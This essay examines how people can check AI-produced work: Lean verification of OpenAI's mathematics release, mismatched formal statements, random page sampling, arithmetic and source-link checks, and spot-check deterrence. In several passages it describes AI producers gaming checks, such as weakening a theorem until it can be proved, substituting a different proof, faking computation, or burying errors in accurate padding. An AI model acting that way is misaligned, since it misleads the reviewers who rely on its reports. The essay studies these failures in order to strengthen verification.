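People still have to trust the kernel. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) lists regress, specification and utility as three fundamental failings of automated proof. The regress is real but much less troublesome than the one for AI summarizers. Unlike a summarizer, the kernel applies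 the same fixed rules to every proof, so its record in one branch of mathematics is good evidence of its reliability in another. Experts can also inspect the kernel and write a second one to check its results.

Lean also accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so that people can work on a project in stages. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a project can run without errors while its central theorem still depends on such a gap, or while it proves something weaker than the paper claims. A program can search for gaps, but judging whether the theorem matches the paper's claim takes some understanding of both.

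### The 722 manuscripts

Lean covers only part of OpenAI's October release, about 42% of the main results by the company's count. When outside researchers reviewed the 722 manuscripts, 173 of them (about 24%) had Lean projects. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae.

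Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae later reported that he is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. Checking a complete formal proof in Lean would expose a mistake like the sign error that led to the three withdrawals. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

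Reports differ on who found that error. Infobae credited experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cited OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had found the problems. The difference affects how much we can learn from the withdrawals about OpenAI's own checking. If outsiders found the error within a day, OpenAI's review had missed something others could find quickly.

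Other evidence suggests that the company's review misses errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on prominent problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. These preprints may not belong to the October release, and the people who reported the result also work on the tool, so the result isn't an independent estimate of how many of the 722 contain errors.

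An exact check also helps only people who can run it. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Until the proof is public, other mathematicians have to rely on OpenAI and its committee.

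### Errors in the formal statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement matches the manuscript. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches in 201 main results from OpenAI's Lean projects. One manuscript claims that a two-dimensional shape with certain properties exists. The formal statement doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional, so a higher-dimensional one would satisfy it. OpenAI's notes disclose the omission, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know about it.

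The mismatch is hard to see because the main theorem in Lean consists of little more than the name "MainStatement", whose meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the project. Shen and colleagues' tool follows the references from the theorem and ignores the proofs. Here it picked out 24 of 4,550 definitions and other declarations, so a mathematician could read everything that determines the statement's meaning. An AI reviewer based on GPT-6 Astra had access to the whole project but wrongly reported that the statement matched the claim. It had concentrated on details of the proof, which Lean had already checked.

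This review is preliminary. The researchers mostly compared the formal statements with descriptions in the Lean files and have not yet confirmed possible mismatches against the manuscripts, so nobody knows how common mismatches are in OpenAI's release.

In another project, a formal statement was nearly empty. The theorem concerned a series of random changes that average zero, given what has happened before. One version also required each change to be known in advance. A change that is known in advance and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only series in which nothing changes. Lean accepted it because it was true. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this version and the corrected one among its 197 cases from 18 projects, which test whether AI models can spot such mismatches.

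The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the 197 statements correctly. Its published scores imply that it caught 92 of 110 mismatches (84%) and wrongly rejected 16 of 87 sound statements (18%). If one formal statement in ten were wrong, about 2.2% of those approved by a reviewer with these rates would be wrong. That would be a useful reduction, but the estimate depends on how well the test represents other statements. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the answer key, and a person reviewed only the cases where it was uncertain. If the two models make the same errors, the test would count some of those errors as correct answers.

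People can also make the statement easier to check. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that shows each condition of a Lean theorem next to the assumption it represents in the paper, and marks any condition the paper leaves unstated. One paper needed about 26,000 lines of Lean, but its authors could confirm the conditions one by one without reading the proofs. On another of their papers, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two, neither of them a main result, that nobody could repair without changing the claim. Settling the formal statement before the producer starts on the proof would be safer still, because a producer that can't prove the intended theorem might otherwise weaken it until it can.

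### A correct theorem and a different proof

A formal statement can match the theorem in a paper even if the formal proof doesn't match the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave an AI model a wrong proof that factored the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When asked to write the proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A reader would have been wrong to take this as confirmation of the original proof.

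Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. At another, both the bound and its proof differ. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, as Hindustan Times reported.

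The difference isn't a decisive error for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it may be for someone who wants to use the four-derivative result in another proof, because Lean hasn't confirmed that result. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, though a mathematician can still check a particular statement, as in Wentworth's example.

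### Ordinary reports, plans and research

Structure removes the need to trust a summarizer for the parts of an output whose correctness people can state exactly, and most ordinary work has some such parts. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Wei points out that preparation can make checking much easier. Code is tedious to check by reading, but a good set of tests makes it quick. He also gives examples of things that are harder to check than to produce, such as the factual claims in an essay, or a new diet whose benefits would take years to establish.

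| Work | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structural calculations | Whether the results follow from the stated loads and formulas | Whether the loads, soil type and list of hazards suit the building |
| Software | Whether it passes its tests or, for small critical parts, meets a formal specification | Whether the tests or specification describe what users need |
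| Budgets and schedules | Whether totals add up and no machine has two jobs at once | Whether the prices and durations are realistic |
| Data analysis | Whether the code and data reproduce every figure | Whether the data and method suit the question |
| Quotations | Whether the words appear in the source | Whether they support the claim |
| Forecasts and recommendations | Very little beyond the arithmetic | Nearly everything |

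Shen and colleagues already use a program to confirm that every quotation their AI reviewer gives as evidence appears in the source. They note that this check doesn't show that the quoted informal description is correct. An exact quotation can also mislead if the source contradicts it two sentences later.

Even partial structure could save the engineer a lot of time. Suppose 70% of decisive errors are in the calculations, where a program catches them all, and the other 30% are in the assumptions. If the producer gathers the assumptions in 20 pages, the engineer might read them carefully in two hours and find 80% of the errors there. The remaining 6% of decisive errors would escape. Between the reading and the damage from those errors, she would lose about eight hours per analysis, compared with 40 for full review.

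If the assumptions were scattered through all 400 pages, she would have to read everything, which would take about 26 hours on average. Even where no exact check exists, the producer can help by putting everything that needs human judgement in one short section. A short list of hazards also makes it easier to notice that earthquakes are missing. But she has to be sure that the program uses only the assumptions on those 20 pages. If it also reads a soil type from a file she never sees, the assumption that matters may not be on the list.

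## Cheap partial checks

Most outputs lack this kind of structure. Even then, the engineer can partly check a clean summary without reading all 400 pages. She can spend an hour testing part of the analysis herself, so that she no longer relies on the summarizer alone. How much this helps depends on which errors she can find in an hour.

### Reading pages at random

At her normal speed, the engineer reads 20 pages in an hour, or 5% of the analysis. If the wrong sign is visible only on page 212, a random 20 pages will include it 5% of the time. Her chances improve if the error leaves traces on other pages. When m independently placed pages show the error and she reads a share x of the analysis, the chance that she reads at least one of them is

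1 − (1 − x)<sup>m</sup>

For 20 such pages, this is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

A clean summary from the summarizer that catches 30% of decisive errors leaves a risk of 7.6%. The table shows what the hour achieves after such a summary, assuming she recognizes the error whenever she reads a page that shows it.

| Pages that show the error | Chance that she reads one | Risk if she finds nothing | Average hours saved, after the hour of reading |
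|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.2% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 6.0% | 16 |
| 20 | 64% | 2.9% | 48 |

For an error on a single page, the hour of checking barely changes the risk. It still saves a net 2.8 hours, because it avoids an average of 3.8 hours of later work. If she recognizes only 80% of the errors she reads, as in her full reviews, the risk falls to 7.3% and the net saving is two hours. A check can therefore save time while giving her almost no new reason to trust the analysis.

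Lijo suggests stating such trade-offs as a break-even point, so that readers can apply their own stakes. Here the hour is worthwhile if an escaped error wastes more than about 264 hours. The benefit also depends on the summarizer. After a clean summary from one that catches 90% of errors, an hour of random reading avoids only about 0.6 hours of later work.

When only one page shows the error, every hour of reading is worth about the same, so if one hour is worthwhile, a full review is better still. To bring the risk below 1% by reading pages at random, she would have to read about 350 of the 400. With 20 traces, further reading stops being useful much sooner, and after about four hours without finding one she may as well stop.

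Evidence in real traces is rarely so easy to find by sampling. Many of the failed agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied contained evidence against the error, but such evidence may all be in one chapter, or may make sense only when compared with another page. If the engineer must see both page 212 and page 310 to notice a conflict, a random sample of 20 pages will include both only about 0.2% of the time.

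### More pages, weaker evidence

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) examines what happens when outputs grow but the time for checking them does not. It treats an output as n separate claims, of which a reviewer checks b at random. A bad output contains f false claims and passes if the reviewer checks none of them. The chance of this is the number of ways to choose b claims from the n − f true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose b from all n.

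The table applies their formula to bad outputs with two false claims, when half of all outputs are bad.

| Claims in the output | Chance that a bad output passes five checks | Chance that an output that passes is sound | Checks needed to make that chance 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

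The chance that an output is sound is 50% before any check, and five passed checks on an output with 80 claims barely raise it. To be equally confident in a longer output, the reviewer has to check the same share of its claims. A producer can therefore make its errors harder to find by adding accurate material.

Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures by building outputs from claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. This test mainly checks the arithmetic, since the outputs were artificial and the simulated reviewer never misjudged a claim. They also found that the problem is much smaller when longer outputs contain more errors. If a fifth of the claims in every bad output are false, the chance that a passing output is sound falls only from 82% to 76%.

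A reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes needs even more checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a claim that depends on 100 requirements. In each round, a reviewer picks one at random, sometimes repeating an earlier one, and checks it correctly nine times out of ten. She needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%.

The engineer can do better than chance if she has some idea where to look. When Lijo let an AI reviewer look up only one figure in each flawed financial brief, it found the planted error 32% of the time, while a random lookup would have reached the right line about 15% of the time. It was best at finding figures copied from another company, because these left the same number in the brief twice. The test used only 25 flawed briefs for each lookup limit. If the engineer could also double her chances, she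 would still have only a one-in-ten chance of reaching a single wrong sign in an hour of reading.

### Checks that use knowledge of the subject

A reviewer who knows the subject can test many pages at once. Suppose the safety analysis lists loads of 400, 250 and 150 kilonewtons (a unit of force) on a column, which should add up to 800. If the producer subtracted the last load instead of adding it, the printed total will be 500. The reviewer can find this in a minute without knowing that the error is on page 212. The gap of 300 is twice the last load, which is a clue that the load was subtracted.

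Programs can do much of this work on ordinary documents. The system in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses AI models to extract numbers from scientific papers, then runs eleven kinds of fixed arithmetic check, such as adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total. Another AI model reads the whole paper and looks for quantities whose values differ between distant passages. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives similar rules for accounts. An invoice total should equal the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount, and today's balance should follow from yesterday's balance and the payments since. A failed check shows that the numbers conflict, but someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

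Agreement is weaker evidence than conflict. If the producer wrote 150 for a load that is really 350, the total will be wrong but will still match the list. Psychologists have a similar problem with statcheck, a program that uses the other statistics in a paper to recalculate its p-values, which are the probabilities of results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers ran statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values, about half the papers contained a value that didn't match. But *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) argues that statcheck passes papers that leave out a necessary statistical correction, because their numbers agree, and is likely to flag papers that apply it properly.

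Limits on possible values can expose an impossible result even when nothing else in the document contradicts it. Ten whole-number scores can't average 3.47, and a battery can't store more charge than its material can hold. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used such limits while building a database of how strongly a voltage changes the path of light through crystals. Their software recorded 110 for one crystal, far above any known measurement. The source paper gave 15.5, and the software had taken the 110 from the name of a direction in the crystal. Limits would not have exposed a wrong value closer to the correct one, such as 17.

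They also measured how many errors these checks catch. A comparison with hand-collected values showed that 30 of the 112 values their pipeline had accepted from three papers were defective. Checks that didn't use the hand-collected values flagged 21 of the 30, along with eight others. Symmetry rules, which determine which measurements must be zero in a given type of crystal, caught most of the 21. The checks did worse with correct numbers under the wrong label, flagging only four of 11.

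Equations that link several measurements were more sensitive. In a separate test, they exposed eight of ten realistic errors in single values. They also helped show which value was wrong, because one value can appear in several equations and the pattern of failures narrows down the cause. Few subjects have such exact laws, and even in those that do, the equations miss errors smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

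The engineer can also repeat one decisive calculation, such as the strength of the most heavily loaded column. This can expose any error in that calculation, even a plausible one, if she takes the loads from the building's drawings. If she copies them from page 212, she will repeat the mistake. Suppose the calculation takes her three hours and 30% of all decisive errors occur in it. After a clean summary from the weak summarizer, a matching result lowers the risk from 7.6% to 5.4%. The check saves about 20 hours on average, but it doesn't test the other columns.

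All these checks are weaker than Freivalds' test for matrix products, which covers every entry and has a known chance of missing an error. The engineer rarely knows what share of decisive errors an ordinary check would catch, so she can't say precisely how much a passed check lowers the risk.

### Links from the summary to the source

Many AI tools link each statement in a summary to the passage it came from. If the summary states that the foundations stand on rock and the link leads to a page describing clay, the engineer will see the conflict in a minute or two. She can check 30 links in about an hour, and unlike 30 random pages, they cover every claim in the summary.

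This kind of check can catch mistakes even in people's own writing. For *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the author matched each quantitative claim in a set of published criteria to an exact quotation from its source. Of the first 15 claims, one contradicted its source and four went further than the evidence, although the author had read the papers and was under no deadline. The sample is tiny, but the five mistakes were in writing that probably looked sound.

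A link helps only if it leads to the right evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agents' files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A test that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. The researchers therefore built a program that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 properly supported. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also supported, so an uncertified claim needed further checking rather than rejection.

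More basically, links don't help a reader find what a summary leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in legal documents written with AI. An *error of commission* is present in the text, such as an invented court case or a misquoted judgment, and a lawyer can find it by comparing the text with the record. An *error of omission* is something missing, such as a ruling that decides the case. Williams writes that nothing in the document points to what is absent, so a lawyer can find it only by redoing the work.

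A clean summary that misses the wrong sign contains an error of omission. No sentence in the summary depends on page 212, so no link leads there. The engineer could confirm all 30 links and learn only that the summary is accurate about the pages it covers. Williams's remedy is slightly too demanding, though, because the engineer could find this error by reading the analysis without redoing it. An independent list of hazards would also show her that earthquakes are missing.

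Even errors of commission differ in how easy they are to find. Williams describes a test in which AI systems looked for errors that researchers had planted in the citations of legal briefs. The system that found the most caught 83% but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably found cases that didn't exist, but not passages that misrepresented a real case.

Omissions are also hard to count, because someone has to decide what a document should have included. *One note in three* (2026) describes a review of AI-written medical notes that found almost no important omissions. The notes might have been good, or the review might have dismissed real omissions, so the researchers audited the reported omissions it had rejected. An AI auditor judged 7.5% of the rejections wrong. Developers who claim that a summarizer rarely omits anything important need to do a similar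 check.

### Random inspection as a deterrent

Random reading can also discourage the producer from faking work. Suppose a producer gains G by faking a calculation, loses P if the engineer finds out, and has a probability π of being caught. The producer expects to lose by faking if πP is greater than G. With one faked page and an hour of random reading, π is at most 5%, so the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. If the producer fakes 20 pages, π rises to 64% and a penalty of about 1.6 times the total gain is enough. Random reading therefore discourages widespread faking more easily than a single faked page.

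*SciCheck* (2026) shows the same pattern in tests of a method for verifying that a scientist trained a neural network as claimed. The verifier recomputes ten randomly chosen segments of the training run, which the scientist can't predict. Runs that were one-tenth fake passed between 31% and 49% of the time, depending on the type of network. Runs that were three-tenths fake passed 2% to 4% of the time, and runs that were half fake never passed.

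*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes similar spot checks for AI services, notes that the chance of detection in one round understates how well the checks deter cheating. A producer that fakes one page in every analysis has a 5% chance of being caught each time, but a 90% chance of being caught at least once in 45 analyses. The engineer may discover the cheating only after accepting dozens of flawed analyses, so the checks protect her mainly if they discourage the producer from cheating in the first place.

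The threat of inspection deters only a producer that knows it is cheating and can foresee the penalty. An AI system has no licence to lose, so the penalty would have to come through its training or fall on the company that supplies it. Bowkis and colleagues warned that training against the errors inspectors find may leave the ones they overlook. The threat won't correct a producer that honestly but wrongly believes the building stands on rock. At most, it gives the producer a reason to check its work again.

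The court record is discouraging but hard to interpret. Judges have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, yet Williams refers to a database of more than 2,293 such incidents. In one, the law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output. Some of these lawyers probably didn't know the citations were false. But the use of AI in law has also grown quickly, so we can't tell from the count how many more incidents there would have been without the penalties.

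### Looking where the AI found nothing

A reviewer with many outputs must also decide whether to spend her time checking those the AI flagged or the rest. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a first audit of 350 AI-labelled records found 62 that the AI had missed and only eight that it had flagged wrongly, so the method assigned the next round of checks to unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule about location, the same audit found 28 misses and 12 false alarms, and the method split the checks between the two groups.

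*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a similar choice for SNAP, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the money they pay out. The simulation used public records from 48 states and the District of Columbia, 27 of which started with error rates of at least 6%.

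Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, staff review only the possible errors that an AI system flags. In the second, they ignore the AI and review cases in order of the risk predicted by a statistical model. In the third, they check the AI's flags first, then review unflagged cases in order of predicted risk rather than at random.

In the main simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file, 80% of its flags are real errors, and staff correct 80% of the real ones they review. Checking a flag takes five minutes. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting every error in that part. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions got below 6%.

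| Assumption | AI flags only | Flags, then unflagged cases | Risk order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags 80% of visible errors | 19 | 26 | 25 |
| AI flags 60% | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% | 21 | 27 | 25 |
| AI can see fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can see more kinds of error | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Staff correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 24 | 25 |

When the AI's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, combined review still meets the target in 25 jurisdictions, compared with 17 for AI flags alone. But staff who never use the AI also meet the target in 25. The AI's main benefit is saving staff time. Under the main assumptions, review in risk order typically costs about seven times as much as combined review where both meet the target.

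AI flags alone reach 19 jurisdictions. Perfect detection of visible errors adds only two, while letting the AI detect more kinds of error adds eight. The simulation assumes that the AI can't detect income an applicant never reported, because nothing in the file shows it, so a higher detection rate for visible errors doesn't remove this limit. Williams describes the same limit for omissions.

The results for combined review rest on the generous assumption that a reviewer's successful ordinary check corrects every error in that part of the case, including errors that leave no trace in the file. An experienced reviewer might suspect unreported income and call the household, but one who only rereads the file would have no more evidence than the AI. If staff couldn't find such errors, reviewing unflagged cases would help less. Chohlas-Wood did not test a real AI system, and all the detection and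 correction rates are assumptions.

Combined review can also miss other errors in the cases the AI flags, because staff check only the flagged problem. This is one reason the District of Columbia stays above 6% in the main simulation. When Chohlas-Wood let staff check the unflagged parts of those cases too, all 27 jurisdictions met the target, though usually at a higher cost. The engineer faces the same risk if she confirms a minor error on page 90 that the summary reports, has it fixed, and accepts the analysis without looking further.
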